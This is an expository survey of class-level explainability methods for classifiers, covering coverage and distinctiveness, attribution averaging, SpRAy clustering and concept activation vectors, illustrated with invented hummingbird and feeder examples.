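# Inverse interpretability: finding the input features shared by inputs with the same class label

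## From a class label to the features its members share

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a paragraph or a row of a table, one label from a fixed list. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make such programs understandable to people, has mostly dealt with one input at a time, for example by showing which parts of a photograph contributed most to the label "hummingbird". Inverse interpretability starts with a label and a set of inputs that carry it, and tries to find which features those inputs share and which of the shared features the classifier uses. A feature here is any property of an input that an explanation may name, such as a patch of pixels, a word, a table column, or a visual property like stripes.

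### How a classifier arrives at a label

Image classifiers are mostly neural networks. Such a network receives a picture as a long list of numbers that record the colours of its pixels, and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers in them are activations. From the last hidden layer the network computes one score per class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write out this step for a network with 2,048 activations in that layer, z₁ to z₂₀₄₈:

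score of class c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈z₂₀₄₈ + b

Each class c has its own weights w and constant b. The network assigns the label with the highest score. The softmax formula converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. This doesn't change the ranking.

A class score is a sum, and different activations can add up to the same total. Two photographs may both score high for "hummingbird" because of entirely different activations, so inputs with the same label may have nothing else in common.

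### Three questions about a label

We can ask three similar questions about a class label: why a particular input got it, which input would get it, and what the inputs with that label share. Answering one usually doesn't answer the others.

Most of the literature explains why one input got its label. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used the gradient of the class probability, which gives how fast the probability would rise or fall if each feature of the input increased slightly. They contrasted this with what they called an ensemble view, which ranks features once for all inputs, so that opposite local effects can cancel. Later researchers devised many other attributions, which are scores for how much each part of one input contributed to one prediction. Formal definitions also start from a single input. *On Formal Counterfactual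 Explanations* (2026) defines an explanation problem as a classifier paired with one concrete instance.

The search for an input that would get a given label is inverse classification. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2026), in *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, place it beside two more familiar tasks. Training finds the model f from inputs x and labels y, prediction finds y from x and f, and inverse classification finds x from f and y. In their version the search begins at a given input x₀ and minimises

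(λ/2)·‖x − x₀‖² − ln p(c | x)

The squared distance keeps x close to x₀, the logarithm favors a high probability of the target label c, and λ sets the balance between them. The same approach covers counterfactual explanations, which can show what a loan applicant would have to change to get approval; adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to the input flips the label; and network inversion, which generates an input for a chosen output.

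*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into an explanation method. Its algorithm draws random points in ever wider shells around an input until one gets a different label, then undoes the smallest changes for as long as the new label holds. For one online article that a model had predicted to be unpopular, the algorithm returned two changes: 2,016 more shares for the least-shared article that the article referred to, and 913 more on a measure of keyword popularity. This result is specific to one article and leaves open what popular articles have in common, because another article might need quite different changes. The altered point also need not resemble a real article, which Laugel and colleagues accept because they want to describe the classifier rather than the world.

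Users ask about shared labels. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of questions that people ask AI systems and discussed it with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Six of its question types concern how a model behaves (how, why, why not, what if, how to be that, and how to still be this), but none is specifically about the members of one class. *TalkToModel* (2022), a system that answers questions about a model in conversation, handles the question "Why are instance A and B given the same prediction?" by computing feature importance over A and B together. This may be enough for two inputs, but for a thousand it amounts to the ensemble view, with the same cancellations.

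Few researchers use the name "inverse interpretability". *Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) and *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) use the term "class-level explanations". *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls methods that explain groups of similar instances "cohort-based" and counts them among the less prominent in the literature. Surveys such as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) tend to distinguish explaining a whole model from explaining one outcome, and a class-level explanation doesn't fit neatly into either category. The word "inverse" also causes confusion because it appears in the names of methods that don't start from a set of inputs with the same label. Inverse classification changes an input to change its label,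 and INVERT, the method of *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), links a network's learned representations to concepts that people recognise.

### The formal question

Write f for the classifier, c for the label, and S for the class set, a finite collection of inputs that carry c. Write T for the contrast set, the inputs without that label. A feature h is a yes-or-no test, with h(x) = 1 if input x has the property and 0 if it does not. (A measurement such as petal length becomes a feature of this kind once someone picks a threshold.) Then:

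coverage of h = the share of S with h(x) = 1

distinctiveness of h = the coverage of h ÷ the share of T with h(x) = 1

Neither formula includes the model f, but a third property, use, depends on it. The model uses a feature h if changing h while keeping the rest of the input fixed changes the model's output. The task is to find features, or combinations of features, that are common in S, rarer in T, and used by f.

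In *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, Burkart and Huber (2020) write a local explanation as e(b, (x, y)), a function of a black-box model b, an input x and its prediction y. They write a global explanation as e(b, D′), a function of the model and a dataset D′. Replacing D′ with S gives a class-level explanation, but without a contrast set it can't show which features are distinctive.

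*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines the class space of c as all inputs that the classifier maps to c, including inputs that no one has ever collected. For an image network, some of these inputs mean nothing to a person. Guidotti and colleagues describe how easily researchers can produce such pictures and have a network classify them with 99.99% confidence, such as static labelled "tomato". A beak might therefore have very low coverage over the whole class space of "hummingbird", which is why we use a finite S rather than every input with the label. A claim about shared features then holds for S and for inputs that resemble those in S.

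### A worked example

An invented collection contains 1,000 photographs, 100 of hummingbirds and 900 of other things. Someone has checked each one for three features. A long beak appears in 90 of the hummingbird photographs and 45 of the others, sky appears in 80 and 600, and a bird feeder appears in 30 and 3.

| Feature | Coverage | Share of the other 900 | Distinctiveness | Share of images with the feature that are hummingbirds |
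|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long beak | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 90/135 = 0.67 |
| Sky | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 80/680 = 0.12 |
| Feeder | 0.30 | 0.003 | 90 | 30/33 = 0.91 |

Sky is common in hummingbird photographs but barely helps distinguish them from other photographs. A photograph with sky has a 12% chance of showing a hummingbird, compared with 10% for a photograph picked at random. A feeder is absent from most hummingbird photographs but is a very strong sign of a hummingbird when it appears. Ranking features by coverage alone would put sky far above the feeder, while ranking them by distinctiveness alone would put the feeder above the beak.

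The values in the last column depend on how many other photographs the collection holds. If there were 9,000 others instead of 900, with sky, beaks and feeders equally common among them, the feeder's value would fall from 0.91 to 0.50 and the beak's from 0.67 to 0.17. Their distinctiveness ratios would stay at 90 and 18. Those ratios would change too if the contrast set contained only garden birds, since many garden birds visit feeders.

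Logicians call these two directions necessity and sufficiency. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) instructs a language model that classifies images to treat a feature as necessary if images of the class tend to have it in the examples, and as sufficient if seeing it is enough to assign the class. Coverage is a graded version of necessity, and the last column of the table is a graded version of sufficiency. Both describe a set of examples. The terms mean something stronger when applied to a model. The model still assigns the label when only a sufficient feature is left in the input, and it stops assigning the label when a necessary feature is removed.

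"Coverage" can also mean the share of the whole dataset that satisfies a rule. *Explainable AI for Embedded Systems Design* (2024) describes it this way for Anchors, a method that explains a single prediction with a rule. By that definition, the feeder's coverage is 33 in 1,000, or 3.3%, rather than 30%.

### True labels and assigned labels

So far S has contained the photographs whose true label, the one recorded in the data, is "hummingbird". The assigned label is the one the model gives, and a class set built from assigned labels can contain different photographs.

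Suppose a model misses ten of the hummingbirds, all in photographs without a feeder, and assigns "hummingbird" to the three photographs that show a feeder but no hummingbird. The new class set has 100 − 10 + 3 = 93 members, and feeder coverage rises from 30% to 33/93, about 35%. All 33 feeder photographs now carry the label, so none remain in the contrast set. The feeder was a strong sign of the class and is now a perfect one, although only the rule for sorting the photographs has changed.

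Coverage and distinctiveness can be computed from true labels without a model, in which case they describe the data. If they are computed from the labels a model assigns, they describe what the model groups together, including its mistakes. Guidotti and colleagues draw a similar distinction for simple models that imitate a black box. Accuracy compares the simple model's output with the true labels, while fidelity compares it with the black box's output.

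Baehrens and colleagues and Jemaa and colleagues group inputs by assigned label. Neuhaus and colleagues group a class's training images by true label, and point out that the earlier method of *Salient ImageNet* (2021) averaged over the images that the network had assigned to the class. The choice often matters little on training data. *Salient ImageNet* reports that a standard network correctly classified 98.3% of its training images of house finches, so nearly all of them would be in both groups. The groups differ more on new data, where errors are more frequent, and the misclassified inputs are the ones that interest someone looking for a model's faults. It seems best to keep three groups separate: inputs that belong to the class and are assigned to it, inputs that belong to it but are assigned to another, and inputs that are assigned to it but belong to another.

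### Which features the model uses

All 33 feeder photographs carry the label, but this does not prove that the model uses feeders. Perhaps the three without a hummingbird contain red flowers, and the model uses the flowers.

Four different models could all label a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder "hummingbird". One responds to the bird, one to the feeder, one to either, and one only to both together. An editor makes three more versions of the photograph by painting out the feeder, the bird, or both. The table shows which versions each model labels "hummingbird".

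| Version | Bird model | Feeder model | Either-one model | Both-needed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and feeder | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bird only | yes | no | yes | no |
| Feeder only | no | yes | yes | no |
| Neither | no | no | no | no |

All four agree on the original. Across the whole collection, the feeder model would be easy to identify because it would miss 70 hummingbirds. The bird model and the either-one model are much harder to tell apart. They disagree on three photographs in 1,000, and if the collection lacked those three, no count of labels could distinguish them. An intervention, which deliberately changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, distinguishes them at once.

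But the choice of intervention matters. Painting out the feeder leaves the either-one model's label unchanged, so a tester who tried only that would conclude that feeders don't affect the label. Only the version with a feeder and no bird reveals the dependence. Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature correlated if it often occurs with a class without implying it, spurious if the classifier also uses it as a sign of the class, and harmful if it then triggers the label by itself. The feeder is spurious for both the either-one model and the both-needed model, but harmful only for the either-one model. Neuhaus and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers do label real photographs of a feeder alone as "hummingbird".

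The same gap between the labels a model assigns and the features it uses appears with tabular data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) claims that models of different types can agree in their predictions and still receive different feature attributions. Attributions only estimate which features a model uses, so this is weaker evidence than an edit would be, but it also suggests that models with the same predictions may not use the same features.

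Interventions on real images are easy to misread. In *Salient ImageNet*, crowd workers marked one feature of the house finch class as core, meaning part of the object, and another as spurious. Noise added to the core feature cut the classifier's accuracy by 3 percentage points, while noise of the same nominal strength on the spurious feature cut it by 25. But the noise on the spurious feature also altered the image more on average, by 49.5 against 33.2. When stronger noise on the core feature brought its average alteration up to 49.5, accuracy fell by 60 points, more than the 25 lost with the same average alteration to the spurious feature. Neuhaus and colleagues note that noise tests of this kind showed no significant difference between core and spurious features, which is one reason they looked for real photographs of the spurious feature alone.

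Newer tools make cleaner edits. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) writes an instruction to change one aspect of a picture, passes it to an image-editing model, and compares the classifier's scores before and after. But the editing model may alter the lighting along with the feeder, and then the change in score has two possible causes.

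### Classes without a common feature

A search for shared features can also fail because inputs can get the same label for different reasons. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on the Iris data, measurements of 150 flowers from three species, with *Iris versicolor* as one class and the other two species together as the second. The explanation for *Iris setosa* was that its petals have a smaller area than those of *versicolor*, and the explanation for *Iris virginica* was that its petals have a larger area. Averaging over the class would at least partly cancel these opposite effects and might suggest that petal size hardly matters.

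Such a class is accurately described by a list of alternatives, small petals or large petals. Someone could define a feature "petals outside the middle range" and report it as common to all members, but this only restates the list. For the invented hummingbirds, "long beak or feeder" would cover between 90 and 100 of the 100 photographs, depending on how many of the 30 with a feeder also show a long beak.

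Many class-level methods do not produce such lists. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* averages how strongly each concept is active over a random subset of a class's images, where a concept is a property that people can recognise. The top concepts for "clock" include a watch face and a fast-forward button. The average cannot show whether these occur on the same clocks or on two different kinds.

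Jemaa and colleagues use a union instead. Their algorithm takes each training input that the model assigns to class c, extracts the features that matter for that prediction, and adds them to a pool for the class. The pool can therefore include features that matter for only one input, although Jemaa and colleagues present it as a way to identify the common characteristics of the class. The algorithm then uses clustering to find one interval of typical values for each feature in the pool. For the two-species Iris class, an interval wide enough to cover both small and large petals would also include *versicolor*, and a narrower one would exclude one of the two species.

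A list of alternatives avoids both problems, but it needs a limit. A list with one entry per photograph would cover all the hummingbirds but explain nothing, so each alternative has to account for a minimum share of the class set, and someone has to choose that minimum.

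## Combining explanations of single predictions across a class

One way to build a list of alternatives for a class is to explain each member's prediction separately and then look for patterns among the explanations. These explanations are usually attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Methods differ in how they measure that contribution, and some ways of combining the scores lose those patterns.

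### Attributions for a single prediction

The simplest attribution is the gradient. Baehrens and colleagues explain the prediction for an input x₀ by

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

Here p(x) is the model's probability for the class, and ∇p(x) is the list of its slopes, one for each feature.

A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which is not always the same as importance. Baehrens and colleagues give the example of three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. Horizontal position alone determines the class. But the probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even for horizontal position. The most typical members of a class can therefore have the least informative gradients. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) reviews, reduce this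 problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual one.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the outcome of a game among its players. SHAP, a widely used software package, treats the features as players and the model's output as the outcome. Write v(A) for the output when the model has only the features in a set A, and n for the total number of features. With the weights that *ShapShift* (2026) writes out, the Shapley value of feature i is

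φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A with i) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of the other features, and |A| is the number of features in A. Each term measures how much adding feature i to A changes the output, and the weights make the sum an average over all the orders in which the features could be added. For each input, the values add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output on the training data, as Lin and Fukuyama (2025) explain in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*.

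With two features, both weights are 1/2. For the photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, the label "hummingbird" counts as 1 and any other label as 0. In the either-one model, the bird raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. In the both-needed model, the bird raises the output from 0 to 1 only if it is added second, which again gives 1/2. The feeder also gets 1/2 in both models, so the attributions for this photograph are identical, although only the either-one model would label a feeder alone as a hummingbird.

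LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a plane to the results, whose slopes are the attributions. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it is unstable because the copies are random. When Jemaa and colleagues ran LIME twice on the same inputs, the feature rankings changed every time, while SHAP's stayed the same.

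Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called relevance, to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below it, those neurons get 4 and 2. Each step keeps the total the same, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the class score. Colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap.

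### Single points and global rankings

To illustrate the difference between explaining one point and ranking features for a whole dataset, Baehrens and colleagues use points on a plane, where the points inside a triangle form one class. A global ranking correctly rates the two coordinates as equally important overall, but it hides how their importance varies across the plane. The gradients show that both coordinates matter near the hypotenuse and the corners, while along each of the other two edges the label depends almost entirely on one of them. However, someone who saw only the gradient at a point on one of those edges would wrongly conclude that the other coordinate has no bearing on the class.

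The same paper includes a realistic case of both. Its model predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Baehrens and colleagues averaged the gradients over 4,512 test compounds, which gave a ranking of the substructures that no single compound could have supplied. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations came near the top. The tenth, which very few compounds contained, came 81st. The five substructures that counteract these ten had a mean rank of 138 out of 142.

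But the list is wrong about steroids. Epoxide, one of the nine substructures, raises the predicted probability of mutations in almost all the other compounds that contain it, but its gradient is just below zero in almost all steroids that contain it. Chemists have known since 1983 that epoxide does not make steroids mutagenic. The model had learned this exception from the data, but the average does not show it.

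### Averaging attributions

There are two common ways to average attributions over a set of inputs, and *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both. The first averages the signed scores and then takes the absolute value, which plays down features that count for the prediction in some inputs and against it in others. The second takes absolute values before averaging, which keeps every active feature regardless of direction. Global SHAP rankings usually use the second method, and *φ-Table* (2025) criticises these rankings for leaving out direction, uncertainty and stability.

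Restricting the average to one class gives a class-level explanation. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) builds a template for a class by dividing each example's attributions by the sum of their absolute values, then averaging the results. The division stops a few inputs with very large scores from dominating the average. With plain gradients, those would often be inputs near the boundary between classes, where the probability changes fastest. However, the division also gives an input whose gradients are close to zero the same weight as any other, even if those gradients are mostly noise.

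Suppose that half the members of a class have attributions of +4 and −2 on two features, and the other half have −2 and +4. The average is (1, 1), which suggests that both features mildly favour the class. But in every member, one feature counts strongly for the class and the other counts against it. Checking the sum of the attributions wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 2 for the average and for every member. Averaging the absolute values instead gives (3, 3), which shows that both features are active but hides that they push in opposite directions.

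The table compares this class with two others. (In class C, further features would have to make up for the two negative scores.)

| Class | Attributions of its members | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | half (+4, −2), half (−2, +4) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| B | all (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| C | half (+4, +4), half (−2, −2) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |

The signed average is the same for all three classes. The average of absolute values differs for B but is the same for A and C, even though in A one feature rises as the other falls, while in C they rise and fall together. Each average is computed one feature at a time, so it doesn't show how features combine within a class member.

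### Averaging heatmaps

Images add another difficulty, because the features in a heatmap are pixel positions. Averaging heatmaps across images makes sense only if each position means roughly the same thing in every image.

Suppose 100 photographs of hummingbirds each show the beak in a different place, and 20 of them also have a photographer's tag in the same corner. If every beak and every tag has a relevance of 1, the average heatmap shows 0.01 at each place where a beak appears and 0.20 in the corner with the tag. The tag looks 20 times as important as the beak, although five times as many photographs have a beak.

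*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from comparing two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. The Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap for "horse" was strongest along the bottom and in the lower left corner, where many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Its average for "boat" was strongest along the bottom, where the water was. The network relied mostly on the animals and boats themselves, whose shape and position change from image to image, so its averages showed little more than patterns around the centre. Averaging therefore worked best for features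 in a fixed place, which here were spurious.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) distinguishes where a model finds its evidence from what it encodes. A heatmap for one image shows only where the evidence is. If the pixels on a hummingbird's throat are relevant, the model may be using their colour, their texture or the outline they form. The heatmap would look the same in each case because all three properties belong to the same pixels.

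Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average heatmaps over named parts instead of positions, because a feature can appear in different places in different images. A segmentation model marks regions such as "eyes" or "mane" in each image. The method averages the relevance inside each region, then averages the results for each name across the images. A watermark therefore counts as the same feature wherever it appears. In a test on zebra photographs with watermarks in random corners, the average attribution was 0.0135 for the watermark and 0.0051 for the mane.

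Hinns and Martens offer two ways to treat images that lack a region. The average for that region can leave them out or count them as zero. If 30 of 100 hummingbird photographs show a feeder, and the feeder has an attribution of 0.5 in each, the first average is 0.5 and the second is 0.15. The second is the first multiplied by the feeder's coverage, the share of images that show it. Reporting both would distinguish a feature that matters a lot in a few images from one that matters a little in all of them.

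The method depends on a suitable list of names. For the ImageNet classes, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve regions likely to be typical of each class and edited the answers. A spurious feature missing from the list would not appear in the table. A name also only partly identifies what the model uses, since a model that relies on "eyes" could be using their colour, shape or spacing.

### Taking the union of important features

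Jemaa and colleagues pool the important features of all the training inputs assigned to a class and give each feature one interval of values, rather than averaging. Their tool, XReason+, works on models made of many small decision trees. For each input, it uses a logic solver to find a minimal set of features that accounts for the label.

Opposite signs can't cancel in a union, but a union doesn't record how many members each feature came from or which features occurred together. If a feature counts as important whenever its attribution is positive, classes A and B in the table have the same union, which contains both features. Counting the members for which each feature is important would distinguish the classes, because each feature is important for half the members of A and all the members of B.

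Jemaa and colleagues tested XReason+ on records of network traffic that a model classified as normal or as an attack. They used the class-level explanations to detect adversarial examples, but didn't check directly whether the explanations captured what the members of a class share. The detector counts how many of an input's important features are missing from the list for its assigned class or have values outside the interval. Of 2,821 altered records that fooled the model, it identified 1,731, or 61%. This is weak evidence that the intervals describe the classes well, because Jemaa and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every record would have found all 2,821.

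The union also depends on the method that selects the important features. On the same data, the rankings from SHAP and LIME had average correlations of only 0.14 and 0.18 with those from the logic solver. The correlations are low partly because the solver's ranking has just two levels, for features inside and outside the explanation. Still, a union of the top SHAP features could be quite different from the union in XReason+.

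*EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) explains a model that detects machine-written dialogue. It pools the words that count towards "AI" separately from those that count towards "human". One of its two scoring methods then finds words that are disproportionately common in one of the pools. Unlike averages and plain unions, this method contrasts the two classes, so a word that is frequent in both pools does not rank high.

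The study also compared pools for the whole class with separate pools for each dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as asking a question). The separate pools were better at identifying words whose removal lowered the model's confidence. People had defined these groups in advance, but for many classes nobody knows what the groups are.

### Clustering attributions

Clustering algorithms search for such groups by putting together inputs with similar attributions. Each group then gets its own explanation. For class A in the table, the two groups have average attributions of (+4, −2) and (−2, +4), which match their members' attributions exactly. The coverage of each explanation is its group's share of the class, here 50%.

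Lin and Fukuyama created a very similar dataset of 1,500 points with ten features and three classes. A point usually belongs to the first class if its first two features are both positive, to the second if they are both negative, and to the third if they have opposite signs. A plot of the raw data showed no meaningful groups. They then trained a model that reached 90% accuracy and clustered its SHAP values. They found one cluster for each of the first two classes and two for the third, one for each way of having opposite signs. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) also found two subgroups of one class in simulated data, and they appeared in the SHAP values of three different classifiers.

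The number of clusters is partly a choice. With a finer setting, Lin and Fukuyama got a fifth cluster, because points with two positive features separated further according to a minor feature. This difference was real, but whether an explanation should list it separately depends on what the explanation is for.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to cluster heatmaps. It takes a trained classifier and the images of one class, and works as follows:

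1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, which produces a network of links.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps have a link and D records how many links each one has.
5. Use the eigenvalues to judge how many groups there are, assign the heatmaps to groups, and inspect examples from each.

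The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Groups in real data are rarely so separate, so analysts look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump. (In practice Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which makes sets of different sizes comparable.)

For the Fisher vector classifier and the class "horse", SpRAy found four groups. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in the first, on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings in the second, and on the copyright tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed its role by editing images. The classifier stopped labelling a horse photograph "horse" after they removed the tag, and it labelled a sports car "horse" after they added one. The Fisher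 vector classifier and the neural network had almost the same average precision on horses, 80.5% and 81.6%, so the reliance on the tag had not been apparent from accuracy figures.

Researchers had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so this tested whether SpRAy could find a known problem. SpRAy also found a problem that manual inspection had missed. The neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the edges of the image. The researchers had padded photographs to make them square by repeating the pixels at the border, which for aeroplanes usually produced uniform strips of blue sky. Every other way of making the images square lowered the score for "aeroplane", and padding with random noise lowered it most.

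Clustering avoids the blur of an average heatmap, but it still compares images position by position, so one feature can end up in several clusters. This seems to have happened with the copyright tag, which formed two groups because it was in different places once the upright and wide photographs had the same shape. Hinns and Martens warn that a watermark in many different positions would probably give many clusters.

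One remedy is to cluster the relevances of deeper-layer neurons, which often respond to a property wherever it appears. Delzer and Bender (2026) recommend this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and note that it can also separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as texture and colour. PCX, a method that describes classes by prototypes, clusters the relevances of concepts for similar reasons.

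How well SpRAy works depends on the data. Delzer and Bender found that it worked well on handwritten digits when half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for zero formed two distinct clusters, one for colour and one for shape. But in their wider comparison, SpRAy worked poorly when features were complex or when one of the groups was very small. The problem with small groups is a serious limit for anyone looking for rare faults, which affect few members of a class. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) relies more on human judgement. It uses the output of the spectral analysis to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions, so that a person can look for unusual groups.

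### Searching for unlabelled subclasses

Clusters may also correspond to kinds of input that the labels don't distinguish. If a dataset has only the labels "apple" and "orange", a classifier may still recognise red and green apples in different ways. In *Class Introspection*, Kage and Andreadis (2021) look for such subclasses by computing SHAP values for all inputs with the same assigned label, compressing them to a few dimensions, and clustering the result. Two or more large clusters suggest that the class has hidden subclasses.

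To test the method, Kage and Andreadis gave two digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the same label and trained a network on the result. With 1 and 8 merged, the network reached 97.9% accuracy. Its SHAP values for the merged class formed two clusters, while the same procedure on the raw pixels failed to separate the digits. This suggests that the attributions contain information about the groups that is hard to get from the images directly. The evidence is limited, because the clustering chart they publish is for a different pair, 0 and 1, which the raw pixels also separated. They ran all 45 possible pairs but give no overall success rate.

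Kage and Andreadis acknowledge that merged digits are also easier to find than most real subclasses, and they list several other problems. The result depends heavily on a distance setting in the clustering algorithm, and a poor choice can put the whole class in one cluster or label most of it as noise. Occasionally a single pixel gets an extreme SHAP value and distorts the compression. The compression also ignores which pixels are neighbours, which makes the current version unsuitable for complex photographs. And if the network learns the merged class only as "everything else", its attributions may not differ between the two digits. The method would then fail to discover every kind of input in the class, though the missing distinction may accurately reflect which features the model uses.

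Repeating the analysis with small changes partly guards against accidental clusters. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) does this for a model that predicts the fuel economy of cars. It refits the explanations 100 times with slightly altered data and groups cars by how often they fall into the same cluster. This produced three groups among 157 cars. The number of cylinders was informative for the least efficient cars, and engine displacement for the most efficient. The model predicts a quantity rather than a class, but the same check could be applied to clusters within a class.

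### Attributing the similarity between two inputs

All these methods explain inputs separately and look for common features afterwards. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method that starts from the similarity between two images and identifies the pixels that account for it. The method was developed to study neurons in macaque brains that respond mainly to bodies but also to certain objects, by finding what a body and one of these objects might have in common.

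Their method first passes images through a neural network and finds weights w that predict a neuron's response from the hidden activations z. The prediction is a weighted sum, just like a class score. For two images with activations z and z′, each activation i then gets a weight

βᵢ = (wᵢzᵢ)(wᵢz′ᵢ) / (‖wz‖ ‖wz′‖)

where ‖wz‖ is the length of the list of products w₁z₁, w₂z₂ and so on. The weight is large only if the activation is strong in both images and matters for the response. Added together, the weights give the similarity of the two images, and the method uses this to pick the body image that best matches an object. It then traces every activation back to the pixels with gradients, scales the gradients to the same length, and adds them up in proportion to βᵢ. The output is a heatmap for each image. If the images have little in common, both heatmaps are faint.

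This differs from averaging. Suppose the products wᵢzᵢ are (4, 0, 2) for one image and (0, 4, 2) for another. Their average is (2, 2, 2), which makes all three activations look equally typical of the pair. The formula gives (0, 0, 0.2), which is nonzero only for the third activation, the only one the images share. The low value of 0.2 also shows that the images are not very similar overall.

Lappe and colleagues fitted the weights using only images of a monkey's body. The resulting models also predicted responses to objects, with a significant positive correlation at about 94% of the recording sites in one brain region and 95% in the other. The heatmaps often matched part of an object with part of a body, such as a long, thin structure with an arm. For some objects that strongly activated a neuron, Lappe and colleagues found no shared features. They judged the heatmaps by eye, and suggest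 showing the highlighted fragments to the monkeys to see whether the neurons still respond.

In principle, the same calculation could compare two members of a class, using the weights of the class score instead of those fitted to a neuron, but it would need some changes. The formula squares wᵢ, so a shared feature that counts against the class gets the same positive weight as one that counts for it. A class of 100 images also has 4,950 pairs, and their results don't combine automatically. For example, the first and second photographs may both show a beak, and the second and third may both show a feeder, while the first and third have nothing in common.

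## Concepts extracted from a class's hidden activations

Each member of a class can be described by a few properties that recur in the hidden activations of many members. This is easier than comparing members two at a time, which soon becomes unmanageable. Properties that people can recognise, such as stripes, a beak or a wheel, are called concepts. Because a concept can appear anywhere in a picture, this approach avoids the main problem with averaging heatmaps.

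### Concepts as directions

We can treat the m activations of a hidden layer as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. If photographs with stripes tend to lie in a different part of this space from other photographs, the direction from the others towards them represents stripes. The list of m numbers giving this direction is a concept activation vector.

The simplest way to compute a concept vector is to average the activations for inputs with the concept and subtract the average for inputs without it. Suppose a layer has only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for striped photographs and (2, 1) for the rest. The concept vector is (3, 1), so striped photographs differ mainly in having a higher first activation. *ConEx* (2026) computes its vectors this way, and cites earlier evidence that they are more robust to small disturbances than vectors from a trained classifier.

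Some early methods matched each concept to a single neuron. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) calls this overly simplistic, because networks spread information about a concept over many neurons. The paper also mentions that treating concepts separately is limiting, because an image can contain something fluffy and an ear without containing a fluffy ear.

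### Testing a concept that someone has named

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors and TCAV, a method for testing them on a class. An analyst collects photographs that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the training data. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one hidden layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the side with the striped photographs.

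The next step is to find out whether the class score rises in that direction. Write a for the activations of an input x in the chosen layer, and h(a) for the class score that the remaining layers compute from them. Then:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV score = the share of class members with S(x) > 0

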